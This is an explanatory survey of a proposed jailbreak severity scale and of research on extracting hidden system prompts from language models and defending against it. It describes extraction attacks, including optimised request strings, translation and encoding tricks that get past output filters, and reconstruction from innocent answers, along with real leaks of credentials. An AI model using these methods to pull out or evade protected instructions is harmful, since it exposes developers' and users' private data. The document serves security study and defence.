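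The level depends on scores for four properties of the jailbreak.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. It gets the top score of 4 if the model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that needs an expert to separate good results from bad ones scores lower.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
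- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work scores 0.

The scorer adds the four numbers and converts the total into a level, but a jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 is always rated CJS-0.

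Adding the scores fits a scale on which each level is a multiple of the last. If every extra point multiplies the danger by the same amount b, then

$$b^{\,g+r+w+d} = b^{g}\cdot b^{r}\cdot b^{w}\cdot b^{d}$$

where g, r, w and d are the scores for capability gain, breadth, weaponisation and discoverability. Adding points is then the same as multiplying the four contributions to the danger.

Adding the scores can still give odd results. Suppose all four scores run from 0 to 4. A public prompt that works immediately on many tasks but helps attackers only slightly could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret, laborious technique that finds many expert-level flaws could score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. Most security teams would probably worry more about the second if a hostile government had it.

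The draft deals with such cases by letting scorers raise, but never lower, the final level. They might do so if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is possible soon, or if combining it with another known weakness makes it more dangerous. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the judgement that the scale was meant to standardise.

### The Log4Shell example

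Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a high score. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today is only CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

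A jailbreak's score can therefore fall as public tools improve. It can also rise if someone posts a secret technique online, because that increases the technique's discoverability. An assessment made only on the day of discovery soon goes out of date.

The same rule would probably rate the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension as CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report. That result calls for caution, because the scale's main author was a party to the dispute. It doesn't make the rule wrong, since a jailbreak that reveals only what a free tool can provide gives an attacker very little, but it does make the choice of comparison important. A fair test would give the weaker models the same files, hints and number of attempts, and someone other than the developer should run it.

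CNAS proposed its own four criteria on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic first outlined its scale. Three largely overlap with Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange, throughout a conversation, or during long tasks the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for this, although an attacker who can direct an agent for hours can do much more than one who gets a single answer.

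CNAS also proposes that the government assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity. Developers would then not be grading their own failures, and testing other models would help determine whether a jailbreak had exposed anything new.

### The scale since July

The Frontier Model Forum has also proposed a rating system, Ferreira reported on 10 November 2026. It is modelled on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, and its criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft helped found the Forum, so the proposal may well have grown out of their work in the summer. It is still a proposal, and governments would not have to follow it even if a company adopted it.

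A shared scale also depends on jailbreaks being reported to people who can score them. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Adam Gleave and colleagues write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release, but in his experience they still dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. An agreed scale could help with the disputes over severity, but resolving the other two complaints would require commitments that the CJS draft doesn't try to impose.

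## Extraction of system prompts: experiments and leaks

A model asked for its hidden instructions may generate convincing but false ones, so most experiments use system prompts the researchers already know.

### Asking for the prompt

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tried to recover 853 system prompts from 11 models, including GPT-4. They wrote five extraction requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Running all the requests on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar per system prompt, but they used only the best 15 on that model to save money. None of the models had instructions to keep the prompt secret.

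An extraction counted as approximately correct if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. By this measure, the attack recovered 68% of prompts from Alpaca 7B, 86% from GPT-4 and 95% from the largest Llama 2 model. GPT-4's rate fell to 63% under a stricter measure that required every sentence word for word. More capable models tended to leak more often, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and GPT-4 leaked slightly less than GPT-3.5. Llama 2 and the two GPT models use markers to separate the system prompt from the user's message, but these did not stop the leaks.

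A real attacker can't compare an extracted prompt with the original. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito reasoned that an invented prompt will probably change from one request to the next, while the real one will recur. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained, given the other extractions from the same target. When the estimate was at least 90%, the extraction was correct more than 90% of the time for five models and about 80% of the time for Alpaca 7B. So an attacker can often tell a real prompt from an invented one, at least with models like these.

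### Words, meaning and usefulness

The approximate measure is based on recall, the share of the hidden prompt that appears in the guess:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(p, g)}{|p|}$$

Here p is the hidden prompt, g is the guess, |p| is the number of tokens in the prompt, and LCS is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the prompt "recommend our own pasta in every recipe", the guess "recommend our pasta in every recipe" contains six of the seven words, so its recall is 86%, just below the 90% threshold. The guess "never recommend our own pasta in every recipe" scores 100%, although it means the opposite.

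*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example, in which the hidden prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. On a related measure of word overlap, a version that tells the agent to refuse to do any of this scores 84 out of 100, while a terse version that keeps the task but changes the wording scores 27.

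Measures that compare meaning avoid some of this. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researcher calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is close to 1 for similar texts. The researcher can also run the application with each prompt and compare the answers. This suits cases where the attacker wants to copy a product and doesn't care about the prompt's exact wording.

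Li, Lin and colleagues propose scoring how much the stolen text helps with a further attack. They call this adversarial utility:

$$\text{adversarial utility} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with the extracted prompt}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without it}}$$

If a prompt injection succeeds against an agent 20% of the time without the extracted prompt and 50% of the time with it, the extraction's utility is 30 percentage points. An inaccurate extraction could score well if it contains the lines that help the attack, such as the names of the agent's tools. The score also depends on which further attack the researchers choose, so two papers' results are comparable only if they use the same one.

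Their own extraction method beat earlier ones on this measure by an average of 6.0% on a GPT-4o chatbot and 30.5% on six agents that operate phones, websites and computers. They also found that an existing attack recovered less as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to over 4,000 and became more structured, and when users could see only the final answer and not the model's intermediate steps. Success rates measured on short prompts therefore don't reliably predict how well attacks work on modern agents.

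### Searching for a better request

*PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) replaced handwritten requests with ones found by gradient-based optimisation. The attacker gives the program an open model and a few sample prompts, and it searches for a string that makes the model repeat whatever prompt it has. The attacker then sends that string to the real target.

Finding an extraction string is harder than finding a jailbreak string, which only has to make the model begin with an agreeable sentence, because the extraction string must keep the model copying until the end of the prompt. PLeak therefore starts by optimising for the first part of each sample prompt and gradually lengthens the target. When the researchers used the jailbreak method GCG for extraction, changing only its goal, it did badly on most sets of prompts.

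PLeak recovered an average of 82% of prompts exactly across five sets of prompts and five open models when it built its attack strings on the same kind of model as the target. Strings built on Llama 2 also transferred to three other open models, recovering the full prompt 92% to 100% of the time, though the rate for other pairs of models was as low as 63%.

The researchers then tried four strings built on Llama 2 against 50 chatbots on Poe, a platform where people publish their own bots. They chose bots with public prompts so they could check the answers. At least one string recovered the exact prompt from 68% of the bots, compared with 20% for the best earlier method. The prompts averaged only 97 tokens, so Li, Lin and colleagues' warning about short prompts applies.

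Attackers can also try to extract a system prompt over several turns of conversation. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Agarwal and colleagues raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2% this way.

### Reconstruction from ordinary answers

An attacker may be able to infer a prompt from a model's answers without asking for it. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a small model called output2prompt to infer a prompt from the answers that prompt produces. To attack a system prompt, they asked the application four innocent questions about itself and what it could do, which yielded 64 short statements. Output2prompt then used these statements to generate a guess at the prompt.

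On system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from descriptions of real chatbots, output2prompt's guesses had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the originals. GPT-4o judged that 99% of them would produce similar outputs. But output2prompt had been trained on prompts written in the same way. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, the similarity was 0.90, and GPT-4o judged 65.5% of the guesses likely to behave like the original.

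The method transferred to other models without retraining. The version trained on GPT-3.5's answers reached a similarity of at least 0.97 on GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and two other models. Overlap in wording varied much more, so the guesses generally preserved the meaning better than the exact words.

High similarity scores can overstate how well a guessed prompt reproduces the original's behavior. On one set of user prompts, the average similarity was 0.84, but GPT-4o rated only 44% of the guesses as likely to produce similar outputs. The method also can't recover an instruction that never affected the answers. If a history tutor has a hidden rule to become a futurist when someone types a certain word, an attacker whose answers were all collected without that word will recover only the history tutor instructions.

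*Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method for recovering a prompt from only five outputs, with no training. A company can't easily block such attacks, because any customer might ask the same questions.

### Secrecy instructions and output filters

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to reveal its prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tried this with known prompts on four models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. The average similarity between the extracted and real prompts fell by 6%, from 0.719 to 0.676, though it rose slightly for Claude. A long instruction that described known kinds of attack lowered the average to 0.587, 18% below the undefended score. It is hard to say how much protection this gives without knowing what two unrelated system prompts would score.

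An application can also block replies that repeat a run of words from the prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested a filter that blocked any reply containing five consecutive words of the prompt. With this filter in place, their original attack never succeeded on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or a Vicuna model.

Attackers got round the filter by asking for the system prompt in a disguised form that they could reverse. This recovered 68% to 80% of prompts from the largest Llama 2 model, about 35% from a mid-sized Vicuna model and almost none from Alpaca 7B, which couldn't follow the instructions. As with encoded jailbreaks, the more capable model was more vulnerable. A strict filter can also block useful answers. For example, if a shop's prompt contains its opening hours, the assistant may be unable to tell a customer when the shop closes.

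*PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) compared several defences on 30 application-style system prompts. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which a judge model classified the reply as conveying the whole prompt, averaged over 59 published extraction requests. The translated versions of these requests also ask for the reply in another language.

| Model | Requests | No defence | Secrecy instruction | Word filter | Optimised text |
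| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | Original | 42 | 28 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Translated | 35 | – | 32 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Original | 59 | 51 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Translated | 59 | – | 48 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Original | 27 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Translated | 17 | – | 11 | 3 |

On GPT-4.1-mini, the filter stopped nearly all the original requests but fewer than a fifth of the translated requests that would otherwise have worked. Translation changes every word the filter looks for but keeps the content.

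Models may also fail to recognise a disguised extraction attempt. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) tested 46 system prompts that seven models had refused to reveal when asked directly. When asked for the same text in a common configuration-file format, the models leaked at least part of it 50% to 96% of the time, compared with 4% to 26% for a standard text encoding. The researchers think the models treated formatting as a routine task. This resembles the uneven coverage of safety training that Wei and colleagues described for jailbreaks.

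Sahu and colleagues then had a reasoning model rewrite the prompts with explicit rules, including one that put confidentiality above any other request. Leaks in the configuration format fell to between 4% and 63%, depending on the model. Rewriting the prompts requires no retraining and adds almost nothing to the cost of each reply, but most attacks on the most vulnerable model still succeed.

### Optimised protective text

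The last column of the table shows PSM, in which one language model keeps writing short protective passages to add to the prompt, and a program tests each passage and returns the scores. The goal is to find the passage S that solves

$$\min_{S}\; L(P \oplus S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(P \oplus S) \ge \tau$$

where P ⊕ S is the original prompt followed by the passage, L measures leakage, U measures how well the application still does its job, and τ is the lowest acceptable value of U. The leakage score combines the recall $r_a$ of every test attack a:

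$$L = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a} e^{\beta r_a}$$

With β at 10, an attack that recovers 90% of the prompt adds about 8,100 to the sum, while one that recovers 10% adds about 2.7. The score therefore depends mostly on the attacks that recover the most, and a passage can't score well by stopping only the weak ones.

PSM cut leakage to single digits on all three models and hardly affected the quality of ordinary answers. The attacks in the table also differed from those used to write the passages. But nobody adapted those attacks to the passages, and RPO, a similar protective text, failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack.

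The rates in the table are also averages over single attempts. If each of the 59 original requests had an independent 5% chance of success on GPT-4.1-mini, an attacker who tried them all would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts are unlikely to be independent.

### Defences that need more control

A platform that runs its own model can replace the written prompt with numbers that steer the model but that it can't easily quote. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested two defences of this kind, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, among seven defences on three small open models. On Llama 3.1 8B, both reduced leakage to about 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 5.6 to 7.1 for four defences based on wording. But ordinary answers scored 4.4 and 5.3 out of 10 for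 quality, compared with at least 7.1 for the wording defences.

Yang and colleagues studied why secrecy instructions fail. When an attack succeeded, the model's attention tended to be weaker on the secrecy instruction and stronger on the attacker's request, starting with the first token of its reply. They used this finding to build AREA, a defence that keeps the written prompt and adds a few trained numbers after the secrecy instruction to draw the model's attention back to it. AREA leaked about as little as PromptObfuscation and SysVec, and its answers were rated over 33% better on average. The attention pattern is only correlated with leaks, but AREA's success is some evidence that it helps cause them.

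Another approach, AdvGuard from Nayan and colleagues, looks for attacks spread over several messages. It checks each message by itself and links it to the most similar earlier message in the session. Repeatedly rewording a request produces a growing cluster of linked messages, and a classifier decides whether the cluster looks like extraction or ordinary work, such as editing a text. AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attack messages mixed into ordinary traffic. Against one automated attacker, it caught at least 94%, while two existing detectors caught about 35% and 71%. When every message from PLeak and that attacker passed through AdvGuard, they recovered an exact prompt at most 1% of the time.

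In these tests, one message in ten was an attack, and AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of the harmless ones. If only one message in 1,000 were an attack, that would mean up to about 34 false alarms for every real attack. AdvGuard also can't link accounts used by the same attacker. It wasn't tested against attacks that reconstruct the system prompt from ordinary answers, and it would have little to detect in one that asks only four innocent questions.

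### Prompts behind real products

In February 2023, users got Microsoft's new Bing Chat to reveal a list of its rules, which called it Sydney. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine. Companies rarely confirm a leak so directly, so researchers usually need another way to check whether an extracted prompt is genuine.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito later extracted a prompt from Bing Chat by requesting it in Japanese, although the prompt instructed the model to refuse. The same request in English failed, probably because of an output filter. They extracted prompts in several languages, translated them into English and checked that the versions agreed. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they could also compare the result with a version that Amanda Askell of Anthropic had posted. The extracted prompt matched it closely, with three sentences missing and one added. The same differences appeared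 in every language, so the researchers think Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime.

Custom chatbots, such as the GPTs in OpenAI's store, often consist of little more than a system prompt. In the largest survey, Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six platforms (the GPT Store, Poe and services from Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent). When they could reach an application's developer, they asked the developer to confirm the extracted text. Otherwise, they accepted an extraction only if the same request produced text with a consistent meaning in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers agreed that it was a leak.

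By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, with rates from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions to keep the prompt secret. These instructions may have reduced leaks, but only to a limited extent. Even if all 136 applications that resisted had them, about 80% of the applications with instructions would still have leaked (553 of 689).

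All the leaked prompts revealed how the application worked. About 5% exposed details of the application's tools and procedures, and a similar share exposed private documents. Around 3% contained personal information about the developer, such as a home address. The most serious leaks, 1.6% of the total, included credentials or private system addresses. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to a paid map service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the key.

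Volunteers also collect leaked prompts in public GitHub repositories, and researchers use them as test data. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov took their GPT Store prompts from one such collection, and Li, Lin and colleagues took prompts of 4,000 tokens or more from three others. Errors in a collection can distort the results of experiments that use it. For example, if a listed prompt is partly invented, an attack that recovers the real one will score badly.

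### What "Just Ask" recovered

*Just Ask*, first released in January 2026, reports a 100% success rate in extracting system prompts from 41 commercial models. Zheng and colleagues gave a programming agent 28 strategies for single requests and longer conversations. The agent favoured strategies that had worked on the target but also tried ones it had rarely used. Most models answered a single direct question about their instructions, while eight needed a longer conversation.

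In this study, an extraction counted as successful if the answers had an average similarity to one another of at least 0.7. Only 2% of the extractions were word for word. Another 29% contained specific rules, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A model could write such a description from its training even if it had no hidden prompt, and a model reached directly through an API may not have one.

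The study also gives good evidence that consistent answers can be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of them never gave the right one however the researchers asked. Zheng and colleagues report that consistency correlated strongly with accuracy (0.94) in tests with known prompts, but this is not evidence about cases where there is no prompt to find.

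A few extractions have firmer support. xAI publishes Grok's prompt, and the text extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to it. For Google's open-source programming agent, Gemini CLI, the similarity to the published prompt was 0.87. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, gave its own 6,973-token prompt when asked, then obtained the prompts of the specialised agents that work under it, some of which had at first refused. The extracted prompt of one such agent had a similarity of 0.94 to text that others had recovered from the program's files. These cases show that extraction works on some current products, but they don't support a 100% success rate for hidden prompts in general.

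The adaptive agent wasn't always better than a fixed list of requests. With three attempts each, it scored 0.73 against GPT-4o, slightly higher than Raccoon, a published set of extraction requests, which scored 0.70. On DeepSeek V3, Raccoon scored 0.95 and the agent 0.75. The agent's main advantage was that its results varied less across targets.

### Whether a leak is a security failure

Many researchers treat system prompts as property, because a product built on someone else's model may contain little other original work and because people buy and sell prompts online. Yang and colleagues reported their findings to all six platforms. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid bounties, while the other four acknowledged the risk without rating it. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues don't fit a bug bounty well, because they are not separate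 bugs that can be fixed directly.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included prompt leakage in its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models. It also advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The risk arises mostly when a developer has put something in the prompt that needs protection. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov likewise advise against putting confidential information in prompts or relying on their secrecy to prevent copying. Anthropic publishes Claude's prompts and doesn't try to prevent their extraction, so getting Claude to recite one doesn't bypass a safeguard.

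The strongest argument for keeping system prompts secret is that a leaked prompt can help attackers carry out a worse attack. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in Windsurf, a programming agent, that let attackers use information from its prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files. Hiding the prompt would have made the attack harder to plan, but the tool would still have been unsafe. Keeping the design of the defence MELON secret would also have given only modest protection in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

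How serious a leak is depends largely on what the prompt contains. Leaking a password or customer record is a security failure, and the remedy is to keep such data out of the prompt. If a safety rule works only while nobody can read it, the application needs a stronger control, such as a limit on what its tools can do. Protecting a well-written prompt from competitors is a legitimate aim but harder to achieve, because the product's ordinary answers may reveal enough for them to copy it.
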